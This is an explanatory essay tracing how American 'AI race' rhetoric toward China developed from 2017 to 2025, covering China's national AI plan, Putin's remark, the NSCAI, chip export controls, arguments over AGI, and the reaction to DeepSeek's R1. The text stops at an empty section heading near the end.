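# How AI race rhetoric evolved from 2017 to 2025

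## What was said about AI in 2017, and why was it heard as a race?

Race framing means describing the development of artificial intelligence as a contest between countries that one will win and the others will lose. Since 2017, American politicians, executives and military officials have applied it mostly to the United States and China. Its two most familiar early reference points date from that year. In July, the Chinese government published a national AI plan with targets running to 2030, and in September, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that the leader in AI would rule the world. People who use the framing argue that the rivalry is real and that slow governments need pressure to act. Critics answer that it wins AI companies contracts and light regulation and makes cooperation on safety harder.

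Competition, race and arms race are different claims, though speakers often switch between them. Countries that compete in AI, as they do in cars or medicines, can all end up better off, and the competition has no set end. A race has a finishing line and a winner. In an arms race, a rival's progress is itself a military threat, which gives a government grounds for measures it would not otherwise take. Most speakers in 2017 did not say what the finishing line was, but many of them later said it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

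### The Chinese plan

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP) on 20 July 2017. Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania had translated the full text into English by 1 August, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council set goals for three dates, each with a target size for the industry. A trillion RMB was then worth roughly $150 billion.

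| By | Goal for Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading; China "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB |

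An American reader looking for signs of a race could find them in the plan. One of its stated purposes is to build China's "first-mover advantage" in AI. It describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" in which the major developed countries are already trying to seize the initiative. It also mentions national defence throughout, and one section covers the transfer of AI research between civilian and military bodies for use in command decisions and equipment.

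Other passages in the plan fit poorly with the idea of a race. One of its four basic principles is "Open-Source and Open", although the paragraph under that heading also covers moving technology between civilian and military use. The State Council invited foreign companies to open research centres in China, encouraged Chinese companies to invest abroad, and promised to take part in the global governance of AI and deepen cooperation on AI law. The drafters conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Much of the text concerns factories, farms, courts, hospitals and care for the elderly. The plan does not name the United States or AGI. The closest the drafters came to AGI was a research goal for combined human-machine systems whose learning would approach or exceed human intelligence.

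In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, the translators read the plan in different ways. Creemers argued that it was more like a list for Santa than a moonshot, because it had no single clear objective. He thought Chinese officials were mainly worried about problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, so it was a mistake to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination. Triolo and Webster thought a science ministry that was losing influence had helped shape the plan and had tied its other programmes to AI. They also doubted that any one nation could lead in AI generally, because so many applications depend on local language and data. Kania took the competitive language more seriously. She wrote that China's leaders saw AI innovation as a core part of international competition and had backed this ambition with a detailed agenda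 and significant funding. She thought China might surpass the United States.

These readings can be reconciled, because a government can want to be first in AI and still want AI mainly for hospitals and factories. But the AIDP treats coming first as a matter of rank and industrial output. It never makes the claim that turns a ranking into a race with a prize, which is that the country in second place loses its security or its independence.

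### Putin's remark

The idea that the AI race had a prize came from Putin. On 1 September 2017 he spoke at an "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region for the start of the Russian school year, which organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch. In his opening remarks, published by the Kremlin in *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), he urged pupils to do better than Russia's competitors around the world, and added that by competitors he did not mean enemies.

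Later in the session, Putin said that AI brought "colossal opportunities and threats that are difficult to predict now", and that whoever led in it "will be the ruler of the world", according to the Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017). He then warned that a monopoly in the field would be "strongly undesirable" and promised to share Russia's know-how with other countries. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) gives a fuller version of the promise, taken from the Russian state-funded broadcaster RT, in which he said that if Russia became the leader, it would share its knowledge with the entire world, as it already did with nuclear technology.

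The usual quotation stops at "ruler of the world". Both news reports put that clause in their headlines and the warning in the body text. Meyer complained that "more excitable outlets" had turned the remark into a Russian plan to take over the world with AI. By March 2018 people were quoting the clause on its own. Defense One's *Needed* (2018), a story about a proposed American strategy for machine intelligence, quoted it without the warning or the promise, then turned to the billions China was spending.

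The shortened quotation somewhat distorts Putin's view. He described one country's domination through AI as a danger, but readers of the short version would take it for an ambition. Even so, the full remark is hardly peaceful. His warning about a monopoly makes the same winner-takes-all assumption as the famous clause, and he promised to share the technology if Russia won. In the same session he predicted that drones would fight future wars and that the side whose drones were destroyed would have to surrender. This is plainly arms race framing, and the short quotation omits it too.

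### The first American responses

On 1 November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, spoke in Washington at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank. He also chaired an outside board that advised the Pentagon on innovation, and he later led the commission on AI that Congress created in 2018. He said he had read the Chinese plan and found it simple. In his summary, recorded in CNAS's transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), the Chinese would have caught up by 2020, "by 2025 they will be better than us", and by 2030 they would "dominate the industries of AI". He added that the Chinese government itself had said so.

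Schmidt's paraphrase of the State Council's goals was fair for 2020 but overstated those for 2025 and 2030. The State Council aimed to reach a world-leading level in *some* technologies and applications by 2025, and Schmidt dropped the "some". Its goal for 2030 was for China to become the world's primary innovation centre, which Schmidt changed to domination. The English text of the AIDP does use the word "dominant", but to describe the market's role in allocating resources.

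Schmidt's own forecast differed from this timetable. When an audience member asked how likely the United States was to remain the dominant player in five years, he said he assumed the American lead would continue over that period while China caught up extremely quickly. The two might then be at about the same level, "possibly", and he found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. Journalists focused on the timetable instead. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented it in the headline as his own forecast, and the Washington Examiner's *Google* attributed the plan to "dominate" to China's military. A month later Gregory Allen, a CNAS fellow who had helped transcribe the talk, called it a wake-up call about the end of unchallenged American supremacy in technology.

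Schmidt disliked the phrase "arms race", Defense One reported, partly because he thought defining AI as a weapon was wrong or at best limiting. But he did compare the moment to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, after which the United States founded NASA. He plainly wanted China's published AI targets to prompt a similar national response, and he asked for more money for basic research, visas for foreign computer scientists, and AI requirements in every military procurement. He presented these requests as an alternative to copying China. As for whether fear or a wish to lead would produce the response, he said "I don't care how we get there". Alphabet stood to gain from several of the requests, though that does not make them bad policy. Schmidt was open about the benefit on visas, saying that he wanted Iran's best computer scientists to work for Google.

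Other speakers were more willing to describe a military race. On 30 November, *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia* (Cohen, 2017), a CNN report, quoted Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, warning that the United States faced another "Sputnik moment". Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy and defence contractor, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, made a similar case in an article they sponsored in *The Atlantic*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes their description of the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Transformer treats the article as an early reaction to the AIDP but does not date it.

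According to GCN (2018), Booz Allen also paid for a CSIS report on machine intelligence in early 2018. Josh Elliot, one of the firm's directors, co-wrote it and told Defense One that the US government's October 2016 AI framework had "gone stale" and that the report was meant to calm talk of killer robots. A firm that sells technology to the Pentagon has reasons to encourage worry about China and discourage worry about autonomous weapons, whether or not either worry is justified. Transformer has an interest too, and discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks.

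Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, went further in private. In 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that Altman had told US intelligence officials, from 2017 onward, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. Transformer and Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* both retell the story, so they count as one source. According to Landymore, Altman replied "I've heard things" when officials pressed him for evidence. One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. Nothing in the AIDP points to a secret programme, though a published plan cannot rule one out.

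Farrow and Marantz also described a "countries plan" that Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, proposed the same year. He considered setting powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps in a bidding war for the company's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called it a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation has to fund the company because refusing becomes dangerous. OpenAI dropped the idea some months later, after employees threatened to quit. If the account is right, people at OpenAI had worked out by 2017 how a race could raise money, and had named AGI as the thing at stake. The account came out nine years later, so none of this shaped what the public heard in 2017.

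### Was 2017 the beginning?

The race language began before 2017. In 2014 Chuck Hagel, then US defense secretary, set out a "Third Offset Strategy", which Cohen describes as the idea that advances in AI would define the next generation of warfare. Two studies from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy has also funded, also point to an early start.

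The first of them, CSET's *Mainframes* (2020), searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for a "competition" frame, which it defined as describing AI development as a race between two or more actors. The frame included arms races, Sputnik moments, battles for talent and any other rivalry, between companies as well as governments. The paper sorted uses of the frame by purpose: to explain the state of the world, to motivate a change, or to criticise the frame itself. The number of articles with the frame grew over the period, but its share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before the AIDP. Most uses were explanatory. Americans who used the frame to motivate change came mainly from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. Among foreign governments, those of France and Russia were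 most often connected with that use.

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) widened the search to more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. A program counted an article as using the competition frame when terms such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "Sputnik" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. The study compared this frame with three others: killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. In 2020 the competition frame appeared 728 times and the other three together 734 times. The competition frame's share had again peaked in 2015 and then levelled out. Over the whole period, more than 95 percent of the articles about AI used none of the four frames, and many were plain business reporting.

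The growth in the number of competition articles is a poor guide to how attitudes changed, because coverage of AI as a whole also grew. By the study's own figures, 2020 accounts for about 43 percent of all the competition articles and roughly 45 percent of all the articles on AI, so the share of AI coverage about competition was about the same as before. The data also include some outlets only from 2020, which the researchers did not adjust for, and omit *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*.

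The definition also covers much more than race framing. Three press-release services supplied about three in ten of the competition articles, and Google was the organisation these articles mentioned most, so much of the "competition" was probably between companies. An article attacking the idea of an arms race counts the same as one promoting it, and an article that a cabinet secretary acted on counts the same as one that nobody read. The count would also miss Altman's conversations with intelligence officials.

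So the counts are good evidence that talk of competition was already common before 2017, but they are weak evidence for other claims about that year. The AIDP and Putin's remark may have mattered more for giving such talk an opponent, a set of dates and a sentence to quote than for making it more common. Both series also end before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they can't show whether the frame's share of coverage rose again once AGI became a topic in Washington.

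## How did race talk enter US policy between 2018 and 2024?

In 2018, Congress used a defence authorisation act to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an official body that would address the competition with China. Its instructions, listed in NSCAI's *Preface*, began with national competitiveness and ways to sustain America's technological advantage, so the commissioners started from the question of how to stay ahead. The instructions also covered ethics, the risks of military use and trends in international cooperation.

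### The commission and its successor

Members of Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt became chair and Robert Work vice chair. According to NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios*, the others included Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; and Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google Cloud. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, was also a member.

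In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners warned that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. They also appealed to values, describing the Chinese government's use of AI for surveillance and repression as a "chilling precedent". That is a reason to want a democratic lead, regardless of the commercial interests of the people who give it.

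In 2021, NSCAI's *Final Report* still described the goal of the race broadly. In its executive summary, the commissioners wrote of a "race for AI supremacy" but said it was unlike the race to the moon, because AI was not a single breakthrough. They expected "significant first-mover advantages" because advances in AI build on one another. They also wanted American leadership in microelectronics, biotechnology, quantum computing and several other fields. Neither the summary nor the chairs' letter mentions AGI.

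The commissioners wanted civilian spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Peterson (2021) reported in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* that Congress's existing goals for three civilian agencies totaled little more than $1 billion that year. The commissioners also wanted the Pentagon's annual AI research budget to rise from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion by 2025. Schmidt and Work called the combined $40 billion a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. Chip factories would need perhaps another $35 billion.

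Besides funding, the commissioners told Congress that the Pentagon should be ready to use AI widely by 2025, which meant faster purchasing and better access to commercial technology. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) also proposed a White House technology council under the vice president and easier immigration for skilled workers. According to the chairs' letter, the commission's business leaders were the most frustrated by the government's slowness because they knew that large institutions could adopt AI.

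Schmidt and Work feared that only "a few big companies and powerful states" would be able to make the largest breakthroughs, and proposed shared computing and data for researchers across the country. This would have widened access to AI and also created a large new customer for cloud computing, which four commissioners' employers sold. Critics later focused on such commercial ties.

Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the commissioners thought the United States could compete with China without ending joint AI research or all technology trade.

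The NSCAI closed in 2021, but its staff and several of its leaders carried on through a new nonprofit, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Schmidt announced on 5 October that year and would head. Work and Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had nominated Schmidt to the NSCAI, joined its board. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became chief executive. Miller (2021), in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*, described SCSP as the same team with Schmidt's backing. Schmidt said in SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) that his years on government panels had convinced him that the United States had to "think, organize and compete in significantly new ways".

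As a federal advisory committee, the NSCAI had held public meetings, answered freedom of information requests and released more than 2,500 pages of material. Its 15 members, nominated by politicians of both parties, had to reach a consensus. As a private nonprofit, SCSP had none of these obligations and could keep the commission's programme in front of Congress for as long as its backers wished to fund it.

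Much of that programme had still not been carried out by 2023. That year, Bajraktari told senators in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* that SCSP was continuing the NSCAI's mission, and he again asked for the $32 billion and the White House council. He also urged Congress to fully fund the "Science" half of the CHIPS and Science Act, which it had passed in August 2022. The Pentagon moved slowly too. Transformer puts its AI budget request at roughly $800 million for 2021 and $1.8 billion for 2024. Its starting figure is lower than Peterson's, so the two outlets must be counting different things, but the Pentagon was far from $8 billion on either count.

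### The export controls of October 2022

Race talk had a faster effect on trade. On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to *High Technology Competition*, the rules also barred Americans from supporting advanced chip development in China and applied to foreign-made products that relied on American technology. Nvidia could no longer ship Chinese customers its A100 and H100 chips, which AI companies use to train large models. The Commerce Department first controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, in January 2025, though Transformer mistakenly lists them as covered by the 2022 rules.

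The controls on equipment closely followed the NSCAI's advice. Its *Blueprint for Action* had called equipment the best target because the United States and a few allies made nearly all of the most advanced machines. It recommended that the American, Dutch and Japanese governments refuse, by default, to license sales of the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, to keep China at least two generations behind in chips. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls China's dependence on foreign equipment the "lynchpin" of the October policy, since nearly every Chinese chip factory used American machines.

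On the chips themselves, the administration went further than the commissioners had suggested, and its October rules stopped sales of the best chips to China altogether. The commissioners had warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could substantially damage the American industry. For high-end AI chips, they had suggested only that sellers certify that their products were not going into mass surveillance and report sales to China.

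Transformer, relying on a report in WIRED, traces the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, naming Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Matheny had also worked at Oxford University on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Transformer concludes that the controls were partly a response to the fear that whichever country built AGI first would dominate permanently.

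The overlap shows how ideas from policy research could reach the people writing the rules, but it is weak evidence about their motives. The NSCAI's worries about weapons and surveillance were enough to justify equipment controls without any mention of AGI. The ban on AI chips fits Transformer's account better, because a company would need those chips to train a much more powerful model, but someone worried only about Chinese military AI could also have supported it.

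The controls raised costs for Chinese developers and may also have changed how they worked. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often programmers copied open language-model projects to build on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per China-linked project, compared with 0.012 per American project. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power. The study shows only an association, and some of this would probably have happened anyway in a fast-growing industry. Still, the findings suggest that a chokepoint can become less valuable as the other side learns to work around it.

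### The argument for reaching AGI first

ChatGPT made AGI a subject that officials could discuss in public without embarrassment. OpenAI's leaders had talked about it for years, but now millions of people could try a system that answered questions on almost anything. Senior members of the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI after the release, according to Transformer, which describes three ideas that spread through Washington. Together they make an argument:

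1. AGI is near.
2. Progress around its arrival will be sudden, because AI systems will speed up the work of improving AI.
3. The first country to get there will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that it could dominate every rival for good.

If all three are true, a government should prioritise reaching AGI first over almost everything else, and slowing China down is nearly as useful as speeding up at home. The argument also explains why chips became so central. Immigration reform and school programmes take many years to produce results, so they are much less appealing if the race will be over by the end of the decade.

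Two essays from 2024 made the case to a wide audience. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness" in June. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "Machines of Loving Grace" in October, which is mostly about AI's potential benefits. They agreed more on how soon advanced AI might arrive than on what would follow. Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was plausible, and Amodei thought what he calls "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, though he allowed that it might take much longer. Both were extrapolating from rapid recent progress, which is reasonable evidence about the technology but little evidence of which country will benefit.

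On the second step, Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Amodei also expected a great acceleration, especially in biology, but he stressed that experiments take time and that laws and institutions slow progress. This disagreement affects how much a lead is worth. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, judged from public benchmarks that China was about a year behind. A one-year lead could settle the contest if the jump to far more powerful AI takes three months, but if it takes five years, China would go through the same stages not long afterwards and the United States would have much less time to use its lead. Werner also pointed out that Chinese companies could learn from published methods and openly released American models, or that spies could steal the weights.

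The third step is the weakest. A country leading in AI would have to turn better software into military or economic power before its rivals could respond, and some rivals have nuclear weapons. In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts were still debating whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. In the second case there might be no single winner. The third step also assumes that the winning country can control what it has built. Pressure to be first makes control harder because it encourages companies to cut corners on safety.

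Supporters of the argument don't need to be certain of it to have a serious point. If a lead could be permanent, even a modest chance of China getting there first would justify a large effort, and American restraint would not bind the Chinese government. But officials in Beijing can reason the same way, and Werner worried mainly about what they might do if they did. A government that expected permanent subjugation might try to steal model weights, disrupt the supply of advanced chips or even seize Taiwan, where most of those chips are made. The belief that AGI is decisive could therefore be dangerous well before anyone builds AGI, even if the belief is false.

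The evidence that China was racing to AGI was also weaker than the argument suggests. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba had said they wanted to build it. But Transformer notes that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI programme on the American model would need. Beijing could still change its mind later.

### Three plans for winning

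Aschenbrenner and Amodei started from similar premises but proposed different plans. Aschenbrenner wrote in an essay that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI. He wanted a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Shortly after publishing the essay, he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer reports that the fund now manages over $1.5 billion. It would profit from the spending he recommended, although someone who sincerely believed the essay would also want to invest that way.

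Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", an idea he credited to a draft from RAND, a research organisation. A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips, then offer other countries a share of the benefits. Authoritarian governments could accept the offer by moving towards liberal democracy, or else face a coalition with a superior, AI-enhanced military. Amodei feared what such governments would do with powerful AI, but under his plan the race could end with more countries sharing the gains. China's leaders, though, would probably see the offer as much like the threat, because accepting it would mean giving up their hold on power. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in export controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors while chipmakers such as Nvidia bear most of the cost in lost sales.

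The most official race rhetoric came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel chartered by Congress. Its top recommendation was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI to surpass anything China had created, The Washington Times (2024) reported. According to *America's Superintelligence Project (2025)*, the idea had circulated in Silicon Valley for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought it to a wider public. The commission made its recommendation about five months after the essay.

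The name is somewhat misleading, because the original Manhattan Project was a secret government programme to build a weapon. The commissioners in 2024 wanted the government to give long-term contracts and funding to private AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. In his reported 2017 pitch to intelligence officials, Sam Altman had talked of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and an American panel was now proposing to start one.

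In a memo to Donald Trump's transition team, published as *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), SCSP staff also proposed "moonshot" programmes modelled on efforts such as the Manhattan Project, so that America would win the AGI competition with China. Four years earlier, many of the same people had written that AI was not a single breakthrough and that the race for it was nothing like the race to the moon.

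## What did the "Sputnik moment" after DeepSeek change?

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik 1. Many Americans took it as proof that their country was falling behind, and the rocket that carried it could also have carried a warhead. The launch led to the Apollo moon programme, according to The Hill's *No, DeepSeek isn’t America’s AI Sputnik moment*. Calling an event a "Sputnik moment" therefore implies that a rival has exposed a national weakness and that the government should respond with a similarly large effort.

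Americans had applied the phrase "Sputnik moment" to AI since at least 2017, but one of its best-known uses was about China. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, wrote that the country had its own Sputnik moment when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the best human players of Go. AlphaGo won its last match in May 2017, and China published its national AI plan less than two months later. In Lee's account China had to catch up with an American company, whereas in 2025 people used the phrase to say that the United States had to catch up with a Chinese one, DeepSeek.

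### January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that worked through problems in steps before answering. In some respects it came close to the best American models. The same day, Donald Trump took office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed basic safety reporting on AI companies. The race talk had already started independently of R1. On 21 January, Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the military contractor Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", Transformer reports.

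The larger reaction came about a week after the release. On 26 January Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had written against AI safety regulation, posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day, according to Liu and Widder's *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026), Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that efficient models would reduce demand for its chips.

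Trump responded on 27 January too, calling R1 "a wakeup call for our industries" (Steidler, *China’s DeepSeek AI Coup*) but also a positive. He reasoned that if the reported costs were true, American companies could get the same result for less money (NTD, *Trump Says China’s DeepSeek a ‘Wake-Up Call’ for US Tech Companies*).

Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, was gloomier. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Schumer, 2025), a short statement to the Senate on 27 January, he repeated the Sputnik comparison and said the country would fall behind unless Congress led the way. In a longer speech that week, published as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he said a country that fell behind on AI would fall behind "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally, everywhere". He called R1 "jarring" but said it was nothing compared with what would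 happen if China reached "the ultimate goal of AGI" first. The NSCAI's leaders had not mentioned AGI in their 2021 summary of the race.

The comparison with Sputnik fits badly in one respect, because the Soviets reached orbit first, while DeepSeek was following OpenAI, which had released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. R1 showed that an American lead could shrink within four months, but it didn't show that the United States had lost that lead.

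The reported cost was also less shocking than it seemed. People compared DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million with the more than $100 million spent on some American models. But the figure was for V3, the earlier model from which DeepSeek made R1. It covered only V3's final training run and left out hundreds of earlier experiments, according to Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar point in an essay on 29 January, excerpted in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*. He put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model, at a few tens of millions of dollars. Amodei was defending his company against a cheaper rival, but Allen's accounting supports him.

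### The same model as an argument for different policies

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, used R1 to argue for deregulation. He said it proved Trump right to rescind Biden's AI order, which he believed had hamstrung American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. But Trump had revoked the order on the day R1 came out, before Washington had reacted to it, so R1 was a justification after the fact. Sacks also did not show that reporting requirements had slowed any American company.

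Amodei used R1 to argue for tighter export controls. He wrote that DeepSeek had made them "even more existentially important", because democracies needed better models than China's and should not give the Chinese government technological advantages. Howard Lutnick, then Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, also suggested tighter controls, along with tariffs, according to McKay's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”*. A House committee on the Chinese Communist Party later accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around the rules and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore.

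Others drew the opposite lesson. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) presented the controls as a failure either way, because DeepSeek had either innovated without the best American chips or bought them.

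R1 is a poor test of either view. DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's H800, a weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. DeepSeek had thousands of these slightly worse chips, so R1 doesn't show what Chinese developers would do without American chips. The controls could also still be useful if they kept China a year behind without stopping its progress.

R1 also became a reason to build more data centres, even though it was known for needing less computing power. Liu and Widder found that American officials responded to it by arguing for energy dominance and a faster build-out. This can make sense because cheaper AI may lead people to use much more of it, and a company with both efficient methods and more chips should do better than one with only the methods. But if officials would also treat an expensive Chinese model as a reason to build, their conclusion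 doesn't depend much on the model.

None of these policies was new. The "Sputnik moment" mostly gave their supporters a recent event to cite and made the race framing easier for both parties to use. It had a larger effect on how the government described its policy.

### "Winning the Race"

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to two international meetings on AI safety. He said that building, not "hand-wringing about safety", would win the AI future. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him worrying on another occasion that if America paused for safety, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Vance was assuming that caution would set back only one side. That is a fair objection to a pause that binds only American companies, but a weaker one to an agreement that also binds China.

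The White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", that July. It opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economically and militarily. The NSCAI had rejected the comparison with the moon race, but "Winning the Race" says that America must win "just like we won the space race". It calls for cutting red tape, building AI infrastructure faster and getting government departments, especially the Pentagon, to buy more AI.

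Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, later took the idea further. While ordering the military to integrate AI into a range of its systems, he said that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. He was telling his own department to accept a known safety risk because of a rival, which is a clear example of arms race framing.

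Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's first line made life very hard for people arguing for safety guardrails in China. This is only one person's remark, but it is direct testimony that American race rhetoric can weaken the people in China whom American safety advocates most need.

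Defenders of the race framing argued from values as well as speed. Senator Ted Cruz said that the values of whichever nation won would dominate AI, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) points out that China's rules do require AI systems to uphold "core socialist values". Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, wants the United States to compete hard but thinks Cruz's kind of reasoning is mistaken. American engineers built the internet on open, decentralised principles, yet the Chinese government turned it into a system of surveillance and censorship. He expects the same of AI unless Washington works out what democratic AI is for and promotes it deliberately.

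### AGI or market share

The administration promised victory in its plan, but people in the administration and the industry disagreed about what victory meant. For those who see AGI as the prize, the US wins by building it first and keeping China from building it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine". It rests on the belief, which had spread through Washington after ChatGPT's release, that building AGI first would give a country a decisive strategic advantage. On this view, selling China advanced chips is a bad trade at almost any price.

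Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He told Axios that he measured American success by market share. David Sacks likewise said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack", a term for the chips, data centres, models and software that AI products depend on. Under this idea of winning by diffusion, a chip sold to a Chinese developer can count as a small victory because it keeps that developer dependent on an American supplier.

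Until the summer of 2025, US politics favoured restricting chip sales to China. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI strategy that March, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China leading American hardware, according to Phenomenal World. The administration then blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip made to comply with Biden's export rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied Trump to reverse the decision, arguing that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to go without them. Trump agreed, and the government planned to take 15 percent of the revenue.

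At an Axios event that September, Amodei said that selling these chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted to spread American technology abroad. Each position suited the speaker's company, since AMD earns money from the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers. Transformer, which criticizes both camps, says its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

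Diffusion soon met resistance in China. Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, said on television that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough American technology to get them "addicted" to it. The remark recalled the opium that Britain forced on China in the nineteenth century, and officials in Beijing told developers not to buy the H20. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips, according to Phenomenal World. Diffusion works only if customers accept dependence on American technology, and a government that hears about the plan has good reason to refuse. It might still work in countries without their own chip industries.

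In December 2025 Trump went further and approved sales of the H200, a more powerful chip. *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision To Allow Sales* attacked the decision for helping China beat the United States in the AI race. Both the people selling the chips and the people trying to stop the sales said their aim was to win the race. Axios concluded that the race with China had become "an all-purpose card" that could support almost any position.

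### The chip in four sets of texts

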